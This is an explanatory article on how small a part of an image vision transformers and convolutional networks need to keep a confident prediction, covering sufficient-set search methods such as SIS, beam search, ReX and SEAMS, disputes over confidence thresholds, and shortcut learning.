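# How little of an image vision transformers need for a confident prediction, and what this says about shortcut learning

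## What does it mean for a model to decide from a small part of an image?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it by running many labelled photographs through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the given ones. They measure its accuracy on a test set, which is a group of photographs they kept out of training. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 labels, from dog breeds to traffic lights. CIFAR-10 has much smaller pictures and ten labels, all animals or vehicles.

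Many classifiers give an image the same label when most of it is missing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed confident with 95% of an image's pixels masked, as long as a search had chosen which 5% to keep. This does not directly imply that the model ignores the other 95% or that it has learned a bad rule.

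### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier first computes one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, and $p_k$ is the model's *confidence* in that class. The label is the class with the highest confidence, even if that confidence is low. With 1,000 classes whose confidences sum to 1, the highest can be just 0.04. A confidence of 0.99 also doesn't guarantee that 99 out of 100 such answers are right. Getting a yes-or-no answer from these numbers requires choosing a threshold. Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), in *What is AI?*, describe a melanoma classifier for which a low threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles.

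Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the *vision transformer* (ViT) from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. In its common form, it cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map converts the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels with three colour values each) into a vector called a *token*. The model adds a position embedding to every token, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also puts an extra token at the front of the sequence, the *CLS token* (short for "class"), which starts with no image content.

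The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base-sized model. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. A small network then processes each token separately. By the last layer, the CLS token contains information from across the image, and the model computes its class scores from that token alone. Some other vision transformers have no CLS token and compute the scores from the average of the patch tokens.

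A *convolutional network* (CNN), the older design, slides small filters over the image, so each filter detects its feature wherever it occurs, and the early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A ViT can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, but it has to learn from data which patches are next to each other.

The image has 50,176 pixels, and one patch is about half a percent of it. Five percent is about 2,500 pixels, which is ten patches or a square 50 pixels wide. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) likewise calculates that 100 missing patches are 51% of the image.

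The same percentage can still describe very different inputs. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 × 32 pixels, so 5% of it is 51 pixels. The arrangement of the pixels also matters. Ten whole patches leave the other 186 blank, whereas 2,500 pixels scattered evenly put about thirteen in every patch, so all 196 of the transformer's input tokens contain a little of the image.

### What it takes to hide a pixel

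Most classifiers need a value at every position in an image, so researchers who hide part of one fill the gap with a *baseline*. Carter and colleagues used the average colour over all images. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set the masked values to zero in their experiments, and others blur the hidden area. Each method produces an image unlike any in the training set. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the large grey or black area rather than the lost information, an effect known as *missingness bias*.

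A ViT accepts sequences of any length, so one can also hide a patch by leaving out its token (*token dropping*). Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, prefer this method because it puts nothing in the patch's place. Their argument is convincing for their own use, which removes one token out of 196. It is weaker when only ten tokens remain, because such a short sequence is itself a strange input for a model trained on complete images. It would be less strange after *masked-image pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of images before it learns to classify.

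### Sufficient, necessary, sensitive

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The dog's head is visible and so is its collar. To keep the arithmetic small, take an invented classifier with only two labels, "dog" and "not dog", and treat the picture as three parts. With everything hidden, the score for "dog" is 4 points below the score for "not dog". Showing the head adds 8 points, showing the collar adds 8, and showing the lawn adds 1. Softmax then gives these confidences:

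| Visible parts | Score difference | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Head, collar and lawn | 13 | above 0.99999 |
| Head only | 4 | 0.98 |
| Collar only | 4 | 0.98 |
| Lawn only | −3 | 0.05 |
| Collar and lawn | 5 | 0.99 |
| Head and lawn | 5 | 0.99 |
| Nothing | −4 | 0.02 |

A *sufficient set* is a set of pixels that, when shown alone, preserves the model's prediction according to a stated criterion. If the criterion is a confidence of at least 0.9, the head and the collar are each sufficient.

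A set is necessary if the prediction breaks when that set is hidden and everything else stays. The head fails this test, since the collar and lawn still give 0.99 without it, and the collar fails it for the same reason. Only hiding both brings the confidence down. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) puts the two ideas into one notation. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on the full image, $f_S(x)$ for its average output when only the set $S$ is kept and the rest comes from some reference distribution, and $f_\emptyset$ for its output when nothing is kept. Then $S$ is sufficient, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

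$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$$

and necessary if the image *without* $S$ is about as uninformative as no image:

$$|f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon$$

where $S^c$ is everything outside $S$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the head passes the first test (the gap is 0.02) and fails the second by a wide margin (0.97). The paper gives the general reason: a sufficient set need not be necessary when the rest of the image also holds important features. So the common phrase that a model "needs only 5% of the image" is a trap. It means that some 5% is enough. It does not mean that the model needs that particular 5%, and there may be a second 5% somewhere else that would do equally well.

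Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and most heat maps of what a network "looks at" are based on it. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, point out that a pixel can have high sensitivity even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image, so that removing the pixel would have little effect. The dog example shows this, and also shows that sensitivity depends heavily on which output is measured. The raw score rises steeply, by 8 points, as the head goes from hidden to visible, yet hiding the head lowers the confidence by less than one percentage point. The slope of the confidence at the full image is only about 0.00002, because the softmax output is already close to its maximum. A heat map of the confidence would therefore be almost blank over the head, even though the head alone is enough to settle the label.

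### Smallest, minimal, and by what criterion

Head and lawn together also reach 0.9, but the head does so without the lawn. A *minimal sufficient set* meets the criterion but would fail it if any part were removed. The head and the collar are each minimal, even if the head covers thirty patches and the collar five, although only the collar is the smallest. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that real images often have several minimal sets, and searches each image for as many as it can find.

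The criterion matters at least as much as the search. That paper requires 90% of the full image's score. Carter and colleagues use an absolute confidence threshold, 0.99 in their CIFAR-10 examples and 0.9 on ImageNet. A looser rule requires only that the label stay the same. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50, a standard CNN, correctly labels a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of the photograph's pixels keeps the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Readers need to know which rule produced a figure such as "2% of the image suffices" before comparing it with any other.

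Real classifiers are also less orderly than the invented one, where every part counts towards "dog". Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. Adding at most twenty more pixels from that photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient on its own but insufficient when a few more are added, which makes it hard to treat the pixels outside the set as irrelevant.

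### Shortcuts and the dermatologist's ruler

Whether the model's rule is a good one is a separate question. A bad rule that looks good is usually called a *shortcut*, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. A rule that merely overfits fails on the ordinary test set, so testing on it detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

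In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated the two by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess once the positions changed.

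The most cited example in this field involves a ruler. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford, helped build a skin-cancer classifier from nearly 130,000 images. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018), Novoa said the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if there was a ruler in the picture, because lesions photographed with rulers in their collection were more often malignant. The Daily Beast reported that this pattern arose because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them. A ruler is therefore useful evidence of cancer within such a collection, but it is misleading when someone has measured a harmless mole out of curiosity.

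The ruler story is weak evidence because it was an aside in interviews, with no figure for how much a ruler changed the score. Better-controlled work supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* studied a public image collection in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Inserting such a patch next to a malignant lesion could change the prediction to benign. *CAMEO* (2026) cites experiments by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the image, apparently by relying on rulers, ink marks, hair and frame borders.

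Carter and colleagues connect the ruler to sufficient sets. They point out that if the ruler's pixels alone gave a confident "cancer" prediction, the fault would be obvious. But Novoa said only that a ruler made the verdict more likely, and a shortcut can raise the score without being sufficient for a confident prediction. The lawn in the dog picture, for example, contributes a single point, which is too little to produce "dog" alone. But if a half-hidden dog has a score difference of 0 without the lawn, adding the lawn raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.73. A search for small sufficient sets would never find this shortcut.

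The location of the pixels a model relies on also cannot establish whether it is using a shortcut. Kang and colleagues use the established distinction between *core* features, which belong to the labelled object, and *non-core* features, which merely occur with it. The dog's muzzle is a core feature, while the collar and lawn are non-core. Reliance on non-core features is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but core features can be shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Texture belongs to the object, but a rule that uses texture and ignores shape fails on this image.

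Suppose an ImageNet classifier reports a dog with a confidence of 0.9 from ten patches, about 5% of the image. That same 5% could contain very different kinds of evidence. The patches may show the eyes and muzzle, informative details that a person could also use. They may show the collar, which looks like a shortcut, though proving it requires testing the model on cats with collars and dogs without them. If the search works on single pixels, the 5% may be 2,500 scattered points in which nobody would find a dog. Carter and colleagues coined the word *overinterpretation* for this last case, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that hold nothing meaningful to people. They also found that such patterns carry over to test images, so the patterns are real regularities of the data. They might still be shortcuts if they fail to hold in photographs from elsewhere.

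## How is the smallest sufficient part of an image found?

Every figure for the size of a sufficient set comes from a search, because nobody knows in advance which pixels to show. Testing one candidate means hiding the rest of the image, running the classifier once and reading its confidence, but there are usually too many candidates to test them all. On a coarse 7 × 7 grid, each of the 49 patches can be visible or hidden, which gives $2^{49}$ combinations, about 560 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take nearly 18,000 years. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 image can be hidden separately, the number of combinations has more than 15,000 digits.

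### Why an exact search is out of reach

Extra pixels can hurt a classifier's prediction, as the ladybug that turned into a newt showed. A set of pixels that fails the test may therefore contain a smaller set that passes, so proving that a set is minimal requires testing all of its smaller parts. A set of ten patches has 1,022 of these, which is manageable, but a set of 2,500 pixels has far more than any computer could test.

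Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, formally classify the problem of deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal sufficient one as "DP-complete". A DP-complete problem combines a claim that one example can prove (here, that the set keeps the label) with a claim that one counterexample can refute (that no smaller part of the set keeps it). Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding a second minimal sufficient set is as hard as finding the first, and an image can have a great many. For example, if a classifier reports whether at least half of an image is green, any half of the pixels in an entirely green image is a minimal sufficient set. An image divided into a 7 × 7 grid can have at most about 63 trillion such sets.

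Practical methods therefore return sets that are only *approximately minimal*. One run of the model confirms that the set meets the criterion, but some of its pixels may be unnecessary, and a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image. The reported size is an upper bound, so if a search returns 5% of the image, the true minimum is 5% or less. It is safe to conclude from such a result that a small part suffices, but riskier to conclude that one model needs more of the image than another, because the search may have done worse on the first model.

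### Four patches, three criteria

An image with only four patches is small enough to search completely. Suppose an invented classifier with many labels sees a picture made up of a dog's head, one ear, a collar and some grass, and gives these results:

| Visible patches | Confidence in "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 | dog |
| Head, ear, collar | 0.93 | dog |
| Head, ear, grass | 0.92 | dog |
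| Head, collar, grass | 0.89 | dog |
| Ear, collar, grass | 0.89 | dog |
| Head, ear | 0.91 | dog |
| Collar, grass | 0.88 | dog |
| Head, collar | 0.78 | dog |
| Head, grass | 0.70 | dog |
| Ear, collar | 0.40 | another |
| Ear, grass | 0.35 | another |
| Head | 0.62 | dog |
| Ear | 0.30 | another |
| Collar | 0.25 | another |
| Grass | 0.10 | another |

The three kinds of criterion introduced earlier give different answers for this picture:

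| Criterion | Minimal sufficient sets | Smallest share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Head; collar and grass | 25% |
| 90% of the full confidence (0.855) | Head and ear; collar and grass | 50% |
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | Head and ear | 50% |
| Confidence of at least 0.99 | None | – |

Two studies of the same model and image could therefore correctly report 25% and 50%. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.855 to 0.90 leaves the size unchanged but removes the collar and grass from the results. They were the only hint that the classifier can recognise a dog when no part of the dog is visible.

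### Taking pixels away: Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from the complete image and remove pixels one at a time. They call the result a *sufficient input subset* (SIS), and their criterion is an absolute threshold $\tau$:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the confidence in the predicted class $c$, and $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible. Every hidden pixel takes its average value over the data. The authors also tried zeros, which disturbed the predictions more, and randomly sampled values, which had about the same effect as the average but took longer and gave a different answer each time.

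The program works in two stages. In the first, it hides each remaining pixel in turn, records the confidence, and then permanently removes the pixel whose absence lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until the image is blank, recording the order of removal. In the second stage, it puts the pixels back in reverse order and stops as soon as the confidence reaches $\tau$.

With the four patches and a threshold of 0.90, the program removes the grass first, because the other three patches still give 0.93. It then removes the collar, which leaves 0.91, the ear, which leaves 0.62, and finally the head. When it puts them back, the head gives 0.62 and the head and ear together give 0.91, so it returns those two. It then hides them and searches the remaining patches for another set. The collar and grass reach only 0.88, so the search ends. With a threshold of 0.855, the program would have returned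 the collar and grass as a second set.

Working backwards helps find evidence that counts only in combination. The collar and the grass together score 0.88, but alone they score 0.25 and 0.10, so a program that builds a set by always adding the most helpful patch would start with neither. The first stage also has to run until the image is blank, because on real inputs the confidence can fall below the threshold and rise again as more pixels are removed. A program that stopped at the first dip would return a set that is too large.

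Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single pixel from the finished set drops the confidence below $\tau$. This holds because the first stage tried every single removal when it reached this set, and even the best one left the confidence below $\tau$. The proof does not cover removing two pixels together, or sets the program never tested. If the table instead gave grass alone a score of 0.96, grass would be the smallest sufficient set at a threshold of 0.90. The program would still remove the grass first, return head and ear, find that collar and grass together give 0.88, and stop without testing the grass by itself.

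Searching this thoroughly takes about $p^2/2$ runs of the model for an image of $p$ pixels. That is about 525,000 runs for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and about 4 billion for an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels.

In their later work on overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues therefore replaced the exhaustive test with a gradient, in a method they call Batched Gradient SIS. The mask $M$ holds a 0 for each visible pixel and a 1 for each hidden one. A single backward pass through the network computes

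$$\nabla_M f(x \odot (1 - M))$$

which estimates, for all pixels at once, how the confidence would change if each became slightly more hidden. The program then hides the $k$ pixels with the highest values, those whose loss should hurt least or even help, and computes a new gradient. This takes $p/k$ gradient evaluations. With $k = 100$, the 4 billion runs shrink to about 900 steps.

The estimate is crude because it describes the effect of dimming one pixel slightly and ignores interactions between pixels, whereas the program blanks out a hundred pixels completely. The final sets still pass the threshold, because the program checks them on the model, but they can be larger than the sets exhaustive removal finds, and the guarantee about single pixels no longer holds.

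The choice of search also affects which pixels are selected. When Carter and colleagues kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 image for a small network called ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge. They suspected that the cause was the rule for breaking ties between equally dispensable pixels. When they broke ties at random, by adding noise with a variance of one trillionth to the model's outputs, the pixels lay closer to the centre. The gradient version, run on the same data one pixel at a time, favoured the edges again. Carter and colleagues reply that every set passed the threshold, so each map correctly shows something sufficient. That is true, but which sufficient set a map shows depends partly on how the program searched.

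### Adding patches: beam search

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, use larger units and a relative criterion. They divide the image into the 7 × 7 grid and accept a set of patches $N$ if

$$f_c(x_N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

and no smaller part of $N$ meets the same condition. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each patch is 32 pixels wide, covers about 2% of the picture, and takes up exactly four tokens of a standard ViT.

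A *beam search* builds several candidate sets of patches side by side. To rank the patches, it needs a heat map from another method, which it averages to one value per patch. With a beam width of five, it starts with the five highest-ranked patches as separate sets. It then extends each set in fifteen ways, each adding one of the fifteen highest-ranked patches not already in the set. The model scores all 75 extended sets, and the search keeps the best five for the next round. Reaching a set of ten patches takes fewer than 700 runs of the model, while the grid has 8.2 billion sets of ten.

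The four-patch picture shows why beam width matters. Suppose the heat map ranks the head first and the collar second. A beam of width two starts from both, and its best extensions are head with ear (0.91) and collar with grass (0.88), so it finds both sets. A beam of width one starts only from the head and misses the second set. Wider beams are less likely to miss a set, but they still can. They also depend on the heat map, since a patch ranked near the bottom may never enter a candidate set.

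The method replaces hidden patches with either zeros or pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image. Blurring avoids hard edges that the network might mistake for a feature, and the method rounds the corners of visible patches for the same reason. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) adopted the method with a beam width of five and a blurred baseline. The study used only 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because the experiments were slow.

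Jiang and colleagues use a coarse grid for speed, and also because a search over fine details can find odd pixel patterns that push the network towards a class the way a deliberate attack would. Searching over whole patches makes such patterns harder to find, but it also means the method cannot find scattered pixels of the kind that SIS finds, or any set smaller than 2% of the image.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility: ReX

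ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, needs nothing from the model except its label, so it also works on a commercial system that reveals no confidences. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, accordingly use the same-label criterion:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x_S) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

The method ranks pixels by *responsibility*, a notion from the philosophy of causation. A pixel's responsibility is $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that suffices alone has a responsibility of 1, and a part that needs four others has a responsibility of 1/5.

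In the picture of the dog, the head has a responsibility of 1. The collar and the grass have 1/2 each, since neither keeps the label without the other. The ear has 0, because removing it from any set that keeps the label leaves the label unchanged. ReX would show the model the head first, get the label "dog", and stop at 25% of the image.

Computing exact responsibilities for real pixels is itself NP-complete, so ReX estimates them from large areas:

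1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and tests the combinations. There are fifteen, but one of them is the full image, whose label is already known.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility according to the combinations that keep the label. It then cuts the rectangles of the smallest successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles work only together, it leaves one fully visible while it cuts up the other, and then swaps them.
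3. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels, or when all four rectangles have the same responsibility.
4. It does all this for twenty random starting cuts, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and averages the results.
5. It adds pixels to a blank image in order of their average responsibility until the original label returns.

Repetition matters because a single cut can mislead. If the decisive detail is in the exact middle of the picture, all four rectangles may be equally important, so the cut doesn't show where the detail is. Chockler and colleagues show the effect of repetition on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one starting cut, the map of responsibility is a rough blur. With more cuts, two peaks appear on either side of the person, and by the hundredth cut the highest peak is around the rear tyre. That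 tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

The number of model runs grows in proportion to $2^s nN$, with $s = 4$ rectangles, $n$ pixels and $N = 20$ starting cuts. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the number of runs, whereas exhaustive backward selection would need four times as many.

ReX saves this effort by assuming that important pixels lie inside important rectangles. The ReX paper acknowledges that this can fail when a few decisive pixels sit among irrelevant ones, but reports that no such case arose in practice. However, ReX is unlikely to find such cases because it discards unpromising areas early. It probably favours compact regions for the same reason, so its results are weak evidence about whether a scattered set of pixels would also have worked.

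ReX's default baseline is zero, applied after the usual preprocessing. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, note that this is not necessarily black. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour, zero represents that colour, so the baselines of ReX and SIS are nearly the same despite their different names. ReX returns an empty set if the blank image already gets the right label, whereas SIS returns no set if the blank image reaches SIS's threshold.

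The map of responsibility can also yield more than one sufficient set of pixels. MULTEX, an extension by Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, places a small circle at random on the image and shows the model only the pixels inside it. If the model does not give the original label, the program widens the circle a few times and then moves it towards an area of higher responsibility. Once the model gives that label, the program trims the circle with the same pixel-by-pixel procedure as ReX.

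### Learning a soft mask: SEAMS

The methods so far either keep or hide each pixel or patch. SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues released in July 2026, lets a pixel be partly visible. This makes the problem smooth, so gradient descent, the technique used to train the network, can adjust the mask while the network stays fixed.

Each pixel has an adjustable number $\ell$. SEAMS converts these numbers into a mask $M$ with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible):

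$$u = \mathrm{softplus}(\ell), \qquad M = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Softplus is a smooth function that makes any number positive, and clipping lowers any value above 1 to 1. The *budget* $\alpha$ is the average visibility before clipping, so the mask cannot show more than that share of the image. Because each $u$-value is divided by the mean, raising one lowers the visibility of the other pixels. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25 and four patches have $u$-values of 3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their visibilities are 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. If the first value rises to 7, its visibility becomes 0.875 and the other three are halved. Over many steps, this effect pushes most pixels close to 0 or 1.

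SEAMS also learns the budget. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the masked image, $g$ is the output to preserve, and $\mathcal{A}$ applies random crops, rotations and colour changes so that the mask does not depend on one exact alignment. The weight $\lambda$ is 2. There is no threshold here, only an exchange rate between size and accuracy. Say that $g$ is the confidence and the full image gives 0.95. A mask with a budget of 5% that preserves this exactly costs 0.10. One with a budget of 2% that lets the confidence drop to 0.85 costs 0.04 for its size and 0.01 for its error. SEAMS prefers the second mask, although it would fail the 90% rule by a hair.

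The output $g$ can also be the CLS token's final vector or all the patch tokens, and the choice changes the mask. On a photograph of a sundae, a small ViT gave "ice cream" a confidence of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. Preserving the "ice cream" confidence took a budget of 1.6%, mostly on the white scoop, while preserving the "chocolate sauce" confidence took 1.4%, on the brown sauce. Preserving the CLS vector took 10.5% and covered both the scoop and the sauce.

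The model still receives a rough version of the whole scene when these percentages are measured, which is less true of the other methods' figures. SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same photograph. The distorted copy is rotated, swirled and recoloured to add misleading detail, but it makes up only a fraction $\alpha$ of each hidden pixel. With a budget of 2%, a hidden pixel is 98% blur. The blur removes fine detail but keeps the broad layout and colours.

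How much the blurred surroundings help depends on the picture. Trędowicz and colleagues took finished masks for ten images and replaced the blur with plain grey. Average confidence in the class fell from 0.934 to 0.682. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family, it fell from 1.00 to 0.26, while for a carousel it stayed at 0.97. They treat the gap as a measure of how much a mask relies on the blurred context, and describe their sets as sufficient only together with the blurred filling. On this evidence, a budget of 2% means that 2% of the image is in full detail and the rest is blurred, so it isn't directly comparable to a 2% from ReX.

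The result also varies with the random start. Across five searches on the same ViT with different seeds, the overlap between two masks' visible areas averaged about 62% of the area the two covered together. The masks were largely similar, but none was the only sufficient part.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Unit | Criterion | Hidden areas become | Model evaluations | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
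| SIS, backward selection | Pixel | Absolute confidence | Average colour | About $p^2/2$ | 30–60 seconds per CIFAR-10 image |
| Batched Gradient SIS | Block of 100 pixels | Absolute confidence | Average colour | $p/k$ gradients | 1–2 minutes per 32 ImageNet images |
| Beam search | Patch of a 7 × 7 grid | 90% of full confidence | Blurred copy or zeros | 75 per round at width five | About 10 seconds per image |
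| ReX | Rectangle, then pixel | Same label | Zeros | Proportional to $2^s nN$ | About 6 seconds per image |
| SEAMS | Pixel, partly visible | Trade-off, no threshold | Blurred and distorted copies | 8,000 gradients | About 40 seconds per image |

The times come from different computers, so they give only the order of magnitude. All the methods fill the hidden parts of the image instead of dropping the tokens for those parts, so a ViT still receives its full sequence of tokens.

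### The dispute over thresholds

An absolute threshold limits which images a study can include. SIS applies only to images whose full version already reaches the threshold, so a search at 0.99 leaves out an image at 0.95, even if some part of that image would score above 0.99. The selection also depends on how high a network's confidence scores tend to be. Carter and colleagues tested this by recalibrating their CIFAR-10 networks, dividing all class scores by a constant so that the confidences matched the actual accuracy more closely. Each image's classes keep the same ranking after this change, but for a network called VGG16, the number of test images with a confidence of at least 0.99 dropped from 9,048 to 23.

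Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, criticize the relative threshold in beam search because a set can keep 90% of the original confidence even when the model now ranks another label first. For example, if the full image gives "dog" 0.40, the highest of all classes, the threshold is 0.36, and a set that gives "dog" 0.37 and "wolf" 0.50 passes as an explanation of "dog". On ImageNet with ResNet50, they found that 94% of the sets beam search returned at the usual setting of 0.9 had the original label on top. With the threshold close to zero, only 2% did, and in one case the original label ranked 831st of the 1,000 classes.

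The objection is correct, but it matters less than the second figure suggests. Nobody in this literature draws conclusions from a threshold near zero, and at 0.9 the failure rate is about one in seventeen. If the model's confidence on the full image is above 0.56, then 90% of that confidence is above 0.5, and no other class can be higher. The failures therefore occur only on images the model was unsure about, and a researcher can avoid them by also requiring that the part receive the original label.

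Requiring only that the label stay the same has the opposite weakness. Recalibration cannot affect this criterion, which is an advantage, but it accepts sets that give the model very little confidence, such as the washbasin pixels at 0.04. In another example from the MULTEX work, ResNet50 labels a photograph "tennis racket", and a piece of the player's shorts alone keeps that label. The authors call this concerning, but the evidence is weak throughout, since the confidence is 0.25 for the shorts and only about 0.23 for the sets that include some of the racket. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their sets sometimes have very low confidence, and they leave open whether there is a level below which the sets should not be trusted.

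The ReX group has since made it possible to set a minimum confidence. MULTEX accepts one as an option, and Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of set, called *complete*, which must be both sufficient and necessary and can also have a minimum confidence. Complete sets are generally larger (*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, 2026). A minimum confidence also makes the result depend more on the ranking. In the dog picture, ReX ranks the head first, then collar and grass, then the ear. Adding patches in that order until the confidence reached 0.855 would give the head, collar and grass, or 75% of the image, although either of two pairs of patches would have been enough.

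For the washbasin, a complete set gave a confidence of 0.757, above the 0.6 for the whole photograph, and removing the set changed the label to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler then looked for a complete set that matched the original 0.6. The pixels they had to add lowered the confidence, even though ResNet50 labels those pixels "washbasin" when given them alone. The resulting set covered 82% of the image.

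## How little of an image do transformers need, compared with convolutional networks?

The first measurements, from 2020 and 2021, were almost all made on convolutional networks. Carter and colleagues took every CIFAR-10 test image that their three CNNs classified with at least 0.99 confidence and searched for a set of pixels that kept this confidence. The sets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. They were this small partly because the networks' confidence scores were inflated. After recalibration, the averages rose to 2.9% for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16, the average rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, although only 23 images still reached 0.99 confidence.

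On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a CNN called Inception v3, the average sufficient set covered 9.14% of the image, about 8,200 of its 89,401 pixels. This average includes only the images on which Inception v3 reached the threshold, fewer than half of the 50,000 in the validation set. The size of the sufficient sets also varied widely between classes, averaging 1.1% of the image for "bearskin", the tall fur hat, and 40% for "English foxhound".

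CNNs also differ from one another in how much of an image they need. Carter and colleagues ran a search on each model to rank an image's pixels, then kept the top 10% and set the rest to zero. Inception v3 still labelled 73.9% of the validation images correctly, compared with 77.2% for full images. ResNet50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 45.1%. Resolution could explain part of the gap, because 10% of an image is 8,940 pixels for Inception v3 and only 5,018 for ResNet50. But ResNet50 reached only 68.4% with 20% of its pixels, more than Inception v3 had at 10%.

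Carter and colleagues also ran the search on one vision transformer. They printed examples of small sets that kept its confidence above 0.9, but gave no average size.

### Fifteen models and one search method

Kelly and colleagues made a much broader comparison, running ReX on three models from each of five families with the same settings and random seed. Two of the families, the standard ViT and EVA, are transformers. EVA is a ViT whose pretraining lets it scale to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The other three families are convolutional. Inception applies filters of several sizes side by side, ResNet adds connections that skip over layers, and ConvNeXt is a ResNet updated with design ideas from transformers.

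The researchers picked 1,000 ImageNet images at random, 500 from the validation set and 500 from the test set. The table gives the average share of the image that ReX needed to recover the original label, with the rest of the image set to zero. It also gives each model's accuracy on the 500 validation images.

| Model | Type | Validation images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | CNN | 5.0% | 5.0% | 89.0% |
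| EVA-Giant | Transformer | 5.4% | 5.2% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v2 | CNN | 6.5% | 6.1% | 89.4% |
| EVA-02 Large V1 | Transformer | 6.6% | 6.8% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 Large V2 | Transformer | 7.0% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | CNN | 8.1% | 7.8% | 88.0% |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | 9.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| ViT-Huge V2 | Transformer | 10.3% | 9.5% | 87.2% |
| ResNet152-D | CNN | 13.4% | 12.7% | 82.8% |
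| ResNet152-B A1 | CNN | 14.2% | 13.9% | 82.8% |
| ResNet152-B A2 | CNN | 14.4% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| ViT-Huge V1 | Transformer | 15.6% | 15.2% | 88.2% |
| Inception V4 | CNN | 23.0% | 24.3% | 84.0% |
| Inception V3 | CNN | 23.9% | 24.5% | 80.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | CNN | 25.0% | 25.3% | 81.4% |

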